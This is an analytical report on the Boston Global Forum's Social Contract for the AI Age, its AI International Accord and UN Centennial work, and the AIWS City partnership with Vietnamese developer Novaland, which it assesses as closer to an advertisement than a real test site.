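Many of the individual rights in the Social Contract for the AI Age, including privacy, free expression, education and fair trials, were already in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. More unusually, a person's good works would earn a recognised "value" that could be exchanged for money, products or services. The contract also provides for a system to monitor and evaluate individuals, governments and companies by how well they uphold common norms. It does not say whether the two schemes would be linked. If they were, the result could come close to the scoring of citizens that the Universal Guidelines for AI reject.

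Enforcement would depend on institutions that did not exist. The UN would adopt a convention on AI and set up a specialised agency, and the Democratic Alliance would serve as "the global authority to enforce" the contract. Companies would have incentives to trade only with firms and countries that upheld the contract and endorsed "Supply Chain 2020". "The Social Contract for the AI Age" describes this only as a new global supply chain and does not specify who would pay for the incentives.

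The trade clause addresses a real problem, which is that governments have little reason to join first. "Social Contract for the AI Age" compares the contract to TCP/IP, the protocols that let computers on different networks communicate. But a network that adopted TCP/IP could exchange data with others at once, while a government that adopted the contract would take on burdensome duties and gain little until its trading partners joined. Preferential trade could give it a reason to go first, but only if a large group of rich countries had already agreed to offer it.

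### A town that pools its health data

Suppose 5,000 people in a town with polluted air pool their medical records and home sensor readings in a data cooperative to find out what is causing their asthma. Under the contract, residents control their own records, may manage them jointly with others, and may withhold them from businesses. A local association can run the pool, and the government must make sure that the community can control the data and analyse it with AI. A drug company that wants access must respect the data ownership rules and submit to audits. An AI assistant under the residents' control might check each request against the terms they agreed to.

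Difficulties start when people disagree. A resident who leaves the cooperative may want to take her records with her. Her right to control her own data suggests that she can, but the fifth principle gives control to the community, which may already have used her records to train a model. It is also unclear whether a majority could sell access to all the pooled data over a minority's objections.

The Social Contract for the AI Age requires individuals to provide "critical personal information" and gives the census as an example. In an epidemic, a health minister could argue that asthma records are just as critical. The contract requires "appropriate data protection" in such cases but sets no limit on what the state may collect.

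The contract gives residents a right to due process but provides no court or regulator to hear their complaints. Residents of the European Union would do better to rely on its General Data Protection Regulation, which since 2018 has given people enforceable rights to see their data and, in some cases, to have it erased. The contract's main addition is the idea that a community can hold data together and bargain over its use. This was useful, but it needed rules on voting, leaving and selling.

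### Conflicts in the text

The Social Contract for the AI Age gives individuals the right to visit any website or news service "without restriction" and guarantees freedom of expression online, but it also prohibits them from spreading disinformation or hate. These clauses are partly compatible, since a person could be free to read anything while facing limits on what they publish. Version 1.0 supports this reading because it extended the right of access to sites that governments do not recognise, which suggests that the right was meant to counter state censorship. But the guarantee of free expression still conflicts with the ban on disinformation unless somebody defines disinformation, and governments that censor the web often claim to be fighting falsehoods.

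Club de Madrid and the Boston Global Forum returned to the problem at a second policy lab a year later. Their report, *Fundamental Rights in AI & Digital Societies* (2021), called for a balance between free speech and "the imperative to have a common truth". It offered AIWS City as a practical model but did not explain how the city would decide what was true.

The choice of enforcer is a more serious difficulty. A UN convention would be open to every state, including China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, but an alliance of democracies would police it. States that could not join the alliance would have little reason to sign. Paul Nemitz, a senior European Commission official, raised a related doubt at the 2020 policy lab, where he called UN enforcement a "noble hope" and noted that such mechanisms had rarely existed.

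The contract is also confusing about AI assistants. It requires communities of users to govern the assistants, which would make the assistants tools of those communities, with no power of their own to balance. To supervise governments and companies, assistants would need some independence from both, but companies build most of them and governments regulate them. "Social Contract for the AI Age" doesn't explain how an assistant would supervise a ministry or who would answer for its mistakes.

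### From contract to accord

Dukakis announced an initiative for an AI International Accord in January 2021. Choucri presented a framework for it on 28 April, at the event where Lambrinidis received his award. Boston Global Forum's *World Leader in AIWS Award and AI International Accord Roundtable* (2021) also lists a UNESCO director, the chairman of India's National Security Advisory Board, and Nemitz as speakers at the roundtable.

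The framework resolves some of the contract's difficulties. It classifies AI assistants as products that need certificates, no longer as a power center, and adds AI innovators and ethics analysts to the list of powers. It changes the Democratic Alliance to a "World Alliance", which removes the most obvious obstacle for non-democracies. It replaces unrestricted access to websites with unspecified "rights pertaining to Data and the Internet", but keeps the duty not to spread misinformation.

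However, the framework is less consistent than the contract on enforcement. The World Alliance is still "the global authority to enforce" the agreement, but national authorities are to take all measures to implement it. Under the framework, firms should also support systems of sanctions, yet Choucri concluded that punishments "do not work", partly because many technology firms are larger than most countries. Her question, "Whom to punish?", was fair, but it undermined her own proposals for penalties.

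The framework also relies on the precautionary principle. In environmental law, this usually means that governments should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against a serious danger. Choucri's version "does not push for regulation" and only encourages people to explore the unknown with care. But she also belonged to a committee led by Nemitz that prepared a Club de Madrid and Boston Global Forum paper for the September 2021 policy lab. One of the paper's headings was "Why law? Why AI ethics is not enough". So the Forum presented both a voluntary consensus and a case for binding law at the same meeting.

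The lab took place online from 7 to 9 September. Its participants included ten former heads of state or government, and NovaWorld Phan Thiet, a Vietnamese resort development, supported it. The organisers called the contract "a recognized tool" but did not say who had recognised it, and they planned five more years of discussions. In *Policy Lab AI & Fundamental Rights*, an account for the Swiss Digital Initiative, outside participant Zahn (2021) put more emphasis on the need for concrete projects such as the initiative's own Digital Trust Label.

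At the lab the Forum and the Club also launched the Global Alliance for Digital Governance. The name recalls the contract's Democratic Alliance, but the new body had no powers. The Forum stated in *Global Alliance for Digital Governance official launched and discussed* (2021) that the alliance "is not an organization" but a network for sharing resources. Its coordinators included Dukakis, Tuan, Choucri, Nemitz and Cameron Kerry, a former acting US commerce secretary. A week later, in *GADG begins with Global Law and Accord in AI and Digital spheres* (2021), the Forum listed the G7 governments, the European Commission and the United Nations among the resources it would coordinate, though there is no sign that any of them had agreed to this.

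Dukakis called for an "AI Bill of Rights" in April 2021, and the White House published a non-binding blueprint with that name in October 2022. In *Dukakis, Tuan, Pentland Say AI ‘Bill Of Rights’ Must Be Global*, Dukakis, Nguyen and Pentland (2023) were more careful this time, praising the blueprint without claiming any part in it.

### The UN Centennial Initiative

Much of this work was done under the United Nations name. In 2019 the Forum and United Nations Academic Impact started "United Nations 2045", a project to imagine the world in the year the UN turns 100. They renamed it the United Nations Centennial Initiative in March 2021. Ramu Damodaran, then the head of Academic Impact, recalled that the idea came from Tuan. They were discussing the UN's 75th anniversary when Tuan asked, "why not think of the UN at 100?" (Boston Global Forum's *Official Launch of the e-book of the United Nations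 Centennial* (2021)).

Academic Impact is an outreach programme for universities, free to join, with more than 1,800 member institutions in over 150 countries. It publicises members' work, runs workshops, and can recognise outside organisations as partners for events and publications. It doesn't negotiate treaties or set UN policy. United Nations Academic Impact's *Members* states that membership "in no way constitutes an endorsement by the United Nations" of an institution or its activities. The Forum was a partner rather than a university member, but partnership could not commit the UN to the contract either. Only member states could do that, through a treaty or a resolution.

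The connection also depended heavily on Damodaran. He left the UN in May 2021, according to Carnegie Council's *Ramu Damodaran*, but still appeared as co-chair of the initiative that September. It is unclear how large a role the UN had after he left.

The initiative's main product was a book, *Remaking the World: Toward an Age of Global Enlightenment*, which Tuan edited and the Forum put online in July 2021. It presents the accord as a way to bind nations to constructive uses of AI, and the contract as the accord's theoretical basis. Its contributors include Abe, Cerf, the former US defence secretary Ash Carter and Judea Pearl. Pearl's chapters are on causal reasoning, his own field, so contributing to the book is weak evidence of support for the accord.

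John Cabot University in Rome did take up the book. Its *JCU launches Tech and Peace Global Initiative with UN Centennial Program* (2022) describes a symposium that October as "inspired and guided by" the book. However, the Forum was a partner in the event and had worked with the university's institute before.

### Adoption and later agreements

No evidence has emerged that any government or UN body adopted the contract or the accord, though official records have not been searched exhaustively. The Forum would have had good reason to announce an adoption, but in May 2023 it still said it was urgent to turn the principles of both texts "into reality" (Boston Global Forum, 2023).

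Governments have since reached other agreements on AI, some of which resemble parts of what the Forum wanted.

| Demand in the contract | Nearest equivalent in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A UN convention on AI | No UN convention, but the Council of Europe has an AI treaty |
| A specialised UN agency | No agency, but the UN has a scientific panel and a dialogue among governments |
| An alliance of democracies to enforce the rules | None |
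| Incentives to trade only with adherents | None |
| A system to evaluate governments | CAIDP's index, which has no official force |

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. States outside Europe can join. Like the contract, the convention is based on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But governments carry it out through their own laws, and it has no alliance to punish governments that fail to comply.

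The Forum had contact with people involved in the Council's early work. Peggy Valcke, vice-chair of the Council's AI committee, spoke at the 2020 policy lab, and the committee's chair, Gregor Strojin, took part in 2021. But the Council did not get the basic idea from the contract, because the committee was already considering a legal text on AI and human rights when Valcke spoke, only days after the contract's release.

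The UN's panel and dialogue grew out of the Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted in 2024. The General Assembly set up both in 2025, the panel to assess evidence and the dialogue to discuss policy. Neither can make binding rules. The organisers of the 2021 policy lab had hoped that their recommendations would support the compact, then only a proposal, but there is no evidence that its negotiators used them. It is also unknown whether the working papers behind the treaty, the panel or the dialogue cite the Forum.

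In the 2021 framework, Choucri was right to urge countries to act before their differences hardened into "lines in the sand". By 2026 there were several competing groups. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a study of a new international body, cites separate texts from the G7, the BRICS countries and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, as well as the Council of Europe's treaty. A single accord would be harder to negotiate now than when she wrote.

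Scholars seem to have paid the contract little attention. MIT's online repository holds a copy under the names of Dukakis, Vīķe-Freiberga and colleagues (2020). Searches of the web and two research databases found no outside academic work that cites it, but they did not include a citation index and may have missed some. The phrase "social contract" is common, so false matches are easy. *The Social Contract for AI* (Snyder Caron and Gupta, 2020), for example, is a separate proposal from Montreal that was published three months before the Forum's final text and does not cite the Forum. It argues that a social contract arises only when society broadly agrees to adopt a technology. By that definition, the Forum's text was a proposal for a contract, since it sought recognition from governments, companies and civil society but included no way of asking citizens whether they agreed.

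The Forum itself has made the most use of these texts. Its *BGF Framework for AI Governance* (2023) adapts a passage from Choucri's chapter on the accord and praises the "foresight and wisdom" of the experts the Forum had brought together.

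## AIWS City in Vietnam and the later finance and government projects

The Social Contract promised people a recognised "value" for good works but did not explain how to measure it or pay for it. The Forum designed AIWS City partly to test the idea. It introduced the virtual city in August 2020 and linked it to a beach resort in Vietnam within a few months.

### A city of accounts and rewards

Tuan's concept note, Nguyen (2020), describes an "all-digital" city with a government, companies, citizens and a civil society. Anyone in the world could become a citizen by accepting the city's standards. The note names an eight-member Board of Leaders, all of whom signed the Social Contract that month. It doesn't provide for elections, which is odd for a city that was supposed to put a contract between citizens and governments into practice.

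Nguyen Anh Tuan gave the fullest plan in *Apply AIWS Ecosystem at AIWS City* (2021). He promised each citizen a "digital home" with secure computing, storage and software. Citizens could study at an AIWS University, sell goods in an AIWS Market, get help with a new business and take virtual tours of the world's museums. The Boston Global Forum's *Nguyen Anh Tuan speaks at Horasis Global Meeting, June 8* (2021) also describes the digital home as an account through which citizens trade their innovations.

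The city's economy would run on "AIWS Value", which combines what a person produces (goods, services, data, ideas) with what they contribute to society. The 2020 note adds the two, while Boston Global Forum's *Applying AIWS Values for Innovations at AIWS City* (2021) multiplies them. Suppose a shopkeeper scores 10 for products and 0 for contributions, and a volunteer scores 0 and 10. Each gets 10 under addition but nothing under multiplication. Someone with 5 of each gets 10 under addition and 25 under multiplication. Multiplication therefore denies rewards to a business that contributes nothing to society, but also to a volunteer with nothing to sell. Neither version has a unit for measuring either quantity.

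Citizens could exchange this value for a digital currency called AIWS Rewards, which they could then exchange for products, services or money. Tuan hoped that it would help reformers and artists whose work pays badly. He did not explain who would supply the money when a citizen cashed in. In his June 2021 talk, he also ranked good works, placing new organisations and political theories, the Forum's own kind of work, first and volunteering and charity last.

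Tuan admitted that the value system was "untested for its utility" and presented the city as the test. Testing such an ambitious idea was sensible, but he did not say what would count as success or failure.

### What went online

In December 2020, *AIWS City, the city of AI Age* (Nguyễn, 2020) scheduled an AIWS Palace and the AIWS University to begin operating on 9 January 2021. Digital homes would open to all citizens on 1 September, along with online houses in honour of Dukakis and Vint Cerf. The Michael Dukakis Institute chose Beowulf Blockchain, a communication software company, to build the platform. Tuan named Google as a second technology partner but did not describe any work by Google.

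Before AIWS Palace officially opened, Tuan told the audience at von der Leyen's award ceremony that the Palace was hosting the event and that the conference was running on Quickom, Beowulf's conferencing platform. This suggests that the Palace was a video meeting, at least on that occasion.

By 2021 Tuan was writing that the platform "has been created". The Boston Global Forum (2021) announced that registration would open on 23 September, three weeks after the date originally set for digital homes. In October, the Forum's *Global Enlightenment Community contribute to building the Age of Global Enlightenment* (2021) said the city had created a community of leaders and thinkers in its first year. The community's first members were contributors to Tuan's book *Remaking the World*, so the Forum already knew them.

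It is unclear whether any citizen ever received a digital home or spent a reward, and no count of users has been found. The Forum still continued to promote the idea. Its *Celebrating Governor Michael Dukakis’ 90th Birthday* calls AIWS City a "beacon of inspiration". The Forum also planned an AIWS City for Ukraine, with digital homes, universities, health centres and markets, to accompany the country's reconstruction.

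### The agreement with Novaland

Novaland, a leading Vietnamese property developer, signed a partnership contract with the Michael Dukakis Institute in the autumn of 2020. It was building NovaWorld Phan Thiet, a resort on 1,000 hectares of the south-central coast, about 150 kilometres from Ho Chi Minh City. An article that the Michael Dukakis Institute reprinted from a Vietnamese business magazine lists the main terms:

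- a Vietnamese branch of the Institute at the resort, with leadership courses that foreign professors would teach online;
- a History of AI House, a Vint Cerf House and a Michael Dukakis House;
- AI summer camps for students;
- yearly ceremonies for the AIWS award.

Giang Son (2020), in *Novaland partners Michael Dukakis to promote $5-billion tourism city*, also listed an AIWS Square among the planned buildings and reported that Dukakis would advise the developer. Neither article mentions any payment to the Institute. The cost of nearly $5 billion was for the whole resort, of which the AIWS buildings would have been a tiny part. The plans also included 36 holes of golf, a water park and more than 20 hotels.

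The History of AI House got the most attention. According to Boston Global Forum's *The History of AI House is preparing for the physical HAI House* (2021), Tuan was to visit the site in late January 2021 to start work. The first exhibits would honour the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Marvin Minsky, and every 31 December the house would announce additions to the history of AI.

### The roundtable and the launch

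On 17 March 2021 the Forum and United Nations Academic Impact held an online roundtable called "A Distinguished City to Honor the United Nations' First Century". The Michael Dukakis Institute's *The United Nations 2045 Roundtable* (2021) lists speakers including the UN's resident coordinator in Vietnam, the head of the national tourism administration and the governor of the resort's province, Binh Thuan. John Quelch, a marketing scholar and co-founder of the Forum, was to speak on how AIWS City would help make the resort a global brand.

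Bui Thanh Nhon, chairman of Novaland and its affiliate Nova Group, told the roundtable that the Institute would "help promote NovaWorld Phan Thiet to the world" (*Speech of Mr. Bui Thanh Nhon, Chairman of Nova Group*). He also announced a $5 million contest for ideas to make Phan Thiet a leading destination for conferences and business travel. Ramu Damodaran of Academic Impact welcomed the combined city as a way to honour the UN's first century, according to Boston Global Forum's *UN Centennial to be marked by creation of a "Distinguished City"* (2021).

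David Silbersweig launched AIWS City on 9 September 2021, at the policy lab that the Forum ran with the Club de Madrid. He described the Phan Thiet version as a pilot project. Vietnam Investment Review's *NovaWorld Phan Thiet* (2021) reported that the UN Centennial Initiative had "chosen" the resort. But the Forum helped to run the initiative, and its sister institute had a contract with the developer, so this was hardly a selection by the United Nations.

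The organisers also expected to bring the Club de Madrid's annual conference to the resort. They first gave the date as 2022 but had changed it to 2023 by the launch. It is unclear whether the conference took place there.

### Novaland's debts and the state of the resort

Novaland ran into serious trouble a year after the launch, for reasons unrelated to AIWS City. In *Novaland tăng tốc triển khai nhiều dự án*, an interview for the newspaper *Thanh Niên* (Nguyễn, 2026), a company executive said that in October 2022 property credit tightened, building sites that had been working fast had to stop almost immediately, and contractors demanded payment. The company kept only a minimal staff. In *Novaland completes first phase of restructuring, targets 'returning to growth' from 2027*, Ngoc Diem and Thai Ha (2025) traced the crisis to a scandal at Saigon Commercial Bank that froze Vietnam's corporate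 bond market.

*Realty developer Novaland revives work on 2 more key projects* (Tuong Minh, 2023) reported that Novaland planned to restart work at Phan Thiet on 19 May 2023. Either the restart didn't happen or it didn't last, because *Novaland battles debt woes despite restructuring drive* (Pham, 2024) reported the following April that construction had long been on hold. The company then owed more than 57 trillion dong, or about $2.3 billion. In May 2025 it announced that it could not repay its debts before the end of 2026, and it had already missed bond payments that year (Tat Dat, 2025, *Property developer Novaland unable to repay $2.3B in debt before 2026*).

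The company has since recovered somewhat. Construction at Phan Thiet had resumed by November 2025. Hai Yen (2026) reported in *Novaland converts bonds into shares as Vietnamese developer advances debt restructuring* that Novaland made a net profit of 1.82 trillion dong ($70 million) in 2025, after a loss of 4.39 trillion the year before. But its borrowings had grown to about 67 trillion dong. My Ha and Nguyen (2026) reported in *Novaland says revenue, profit inflection point to come from 2027* that the resort's land payments were still under official review in April 2026. Novaland's *General Announcement* (2026) records that new terms for its international convertible bond took effect on 16 July.

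The resort itself is partly open. Novaland (2024) lists a water park, two resort hotels, a safari café and a dinosaur park among the attractions that opened there in 2023. In June 2026 the developer's affiliate broke ground on a three-storey health centre for middle-aged and older visitors, due to open in 2027, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *NovaGroup động thổ công trình chăm sóc sức khỏe* (2026).

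No evidence has emerged that Novaland built the History of AI House, the Cerf House, the Dukakis House or AIWS Square. A company's list of attractions could easily omit a small exhibition, so one may still exist. Novaland held its shareholders' meeting at the resort in April 2026. The project's main sponsor, Bui Thanh Nhon, is no longer the company's chairman. Index.vn's *Novaland appoints Bui Cao Nhat Quan as new chairman of the board* (2026) reports that he moved to a committee on strategy.

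### A test site or an advertisement

The partnership could have been useful to the Forum. No community had tried the Social Contract, and a new resort town is a fairly easy place to start because it has few institutions to change. Provincial leaders attended the meetings, and wellness was one of the resort's main attractions. The first residents could, for example, have pooled their health data in a cooperative and voted on who could use it. Bui wrote in the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Working With AIWS City to Create A New Gem For The World* that the contract's vision of a kinder world had inspired him, and he may well have been sincere.

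But the reported terms cover buildings, courses, camps and ceremonies. They include no such experiment, no rules on residents' data and no audit of the resort's AI. A former presidential candidate and an internet pioneer were lending their names to a company that sold holiday homes. Bui expected the partnership to "further increase the value" of a development where people would "have access to the elites of the world".

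The debt crisis explains the lack of buildings better than the lack of an experiment, because a data cooperative requires little construction. In the Forum's defence, Novaland handed over the first homes only in 2022, so there were few residents to take part before the money ran out. Even so, the evidence suggests that AIWS City was more an advertisement than a test site. Neither the Forum nor Novaland has published what Novaland paid, if anything, which makes this harder to judge.

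### How the press covered it

Most coverage of AIWS City in Vietnam's English-language press reads like publicity. Viet Nam News' *NovaWorld Phan Thiet, an AI hub that will gather the world’s elite* has no byline and ends with a long description of golf courses and beach clubs. Its sentence on AI as "a crucial technology" is almost identical to one in Vietnam Investment Review's *Novaland cooperates with Michael Dukakis Institute to add AI*, which the Institute reprinted. Both probably used the same press release. The articles carry no visible advertising label, so it would be unfair to call them paid.

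Another article also appears to draw on material from the organisers. Vietnam Investment Review's *Global forum highlights NovaWorld Phan Thiet as Vietnam’s pilot AI city* (2021) appeared on the morning of the launch, about ten hours before the session began. It describes AIWS City in nearly the same words that Silbersweig used that evening, but presents the description as ordinary reporting.

*NovaWorld Phan Thiet, a global model city initiative to honour UN centenary* (Viet Nam News) and *Local real estate project featured at global forum* (Tuoi Tre News) likewise quote only participants. Giang Son's article is slightly better because it mentions the pandemic's damage to tourism and the province's previous failure to build any large tourism complex, but it doesn't quote any outsiders either. These articles are good evidence of what the partners promised, but they barely show that anyone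 else wanted it.

AIWS City received little coverage outside Vietnam. Boston Global Forum's *Forbes* (2021) reprints part of an article by Annie Brown, who wrote that AIWS City and its wider "ecosystem" had "sparked worldwide interest". In the reprinted passage, she relies on Tuan himself to explain the idea.

The independent reporting is about Novaland's debts. Pham; Ngoc Diem and Thai Ha; Hai Yen; and My Ha and Nguyen all discuss the resort or its owner without mentioning AIWS, so these business reporters apparently didn't think it mattered to the company's prospects. The Vietnamese-language interview in *Thanh Niên* gives the company's own account, but is fairly credible on the crisis because the executive admitted to unpaid bills. The government newspaper's report on the health centre quotes only the partners in that project. A brief search found no Vietnamese-language report of the 2020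 agreement, though a fuller search might find one.

### From the Mekong to Nha Trang

The Forum's partnership with Bui's companies continued into 2022. According to the Boston Global Forum (2022), Tuan signed a memorandum with Nova Group on 23 January for the Institute to advise on a new university in the Mekong Delta and support a "Mekong Smart City". Tuan and Thomas Patterson were soon advising on the university's main building. Boston Global Forum's *AIWS City advise Global Enlightenment landmarks architecture for Nova University, Mekong* (2022) describes a neo-classical design with a "Global Enlightenment Bell" as its landmark. Nova Group's developer ran out of money that October, and it is unclear what became of the university.

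The Forum also turned to Nha Trang, a larger resort city up the coast in Khanh Hoa province, where Tuan had listed an AIWS City office in 2021. The main project there is now an AIWS Film Park. On 12 May 2025, Tuan discussed it with Nghiem Xuan Thanh, the province's Communist Party chief, and a vice governor. Boston Global Forum's *Khanh Hoa Leaders Welcome AIWS Film Park Project in Nha Trang* (2025) says that representatives of a national film association also attended, and calls their presence a sign of "strong national and local support".

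At that stage the park was still a plan under discussion. A provincial party chief's interest helps a project a good deal in Vietnam, but a park also needs land, permits and investors. Officials had also welcomed the project in Phan Thiet, but their support could not protect it when the developer could no longer get credit.

### Government around the clock, and finance

The Forum's newer proposals are about public administration and money. They are at different stages, and some have left little public trace.

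| Proposal | What it appears to be |
|---|---|
| AIWS Government 24/7 | A text describing a model |
| Boston Finance Accord, April 2025 | A text of principles |
| AIWS Bank and Finance Ecosystem, May 2025 | An announced plan |
| Shinzo Abe Initiative's protocol for financial AI | A text |
| Digital asset standards, November 2025 | A text |
| Trust infrastructure with VNPT, May 2026 | A subject of discussion |

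The Michael Dukakis Institute's *AI World Society* sets out the government model, in which public offices would work around the clock in three shifts, with help from AI, to give citizens faster and more open service. Software can already accept a permit application at night, and could check it at once, so the extra staff would be worth paying for only if they could also make decisions. A government would need to know which decisions those were and who would answer for mistakes made at night.

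Dukakis announced the AIWS Bank on 27 May 2025 as an initiative under the Boston Finance Accord. In *Remarks by Governor Michael Dukakis on the Launch of the AIWS Bank*, Dukakis (2025) called it the start of "a new era in global finance", built on ethical AI and blockchain. The interest in digital money went back at least four years, to AIWS Rewards in the virtual city. It is unclear whether the AIWS Bank has a licence, capital or customers.

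The Shinzo Abe Initiative is named after the Forum's first laureate. Its protocol and the digital asset standards would matter only if banks, exchanges or regulators used them, and none is known to have done so. Digital assets include cryptocurrencies and tokens that represent shares or property, so any standards for them would have to fit existing financial law.

VNPT, Vietnam's state telecoms group, could probably do the most with the Forum's ideas. "Trust infrastructure" usually means systems for checking identities, documents and data, which a national telecoms company is well placed to run. If VNPT built such a system on the Forum's principles, outsiders could examine what data it collected and who audited it. The known result so far is the roundtable at Harvard Business School.
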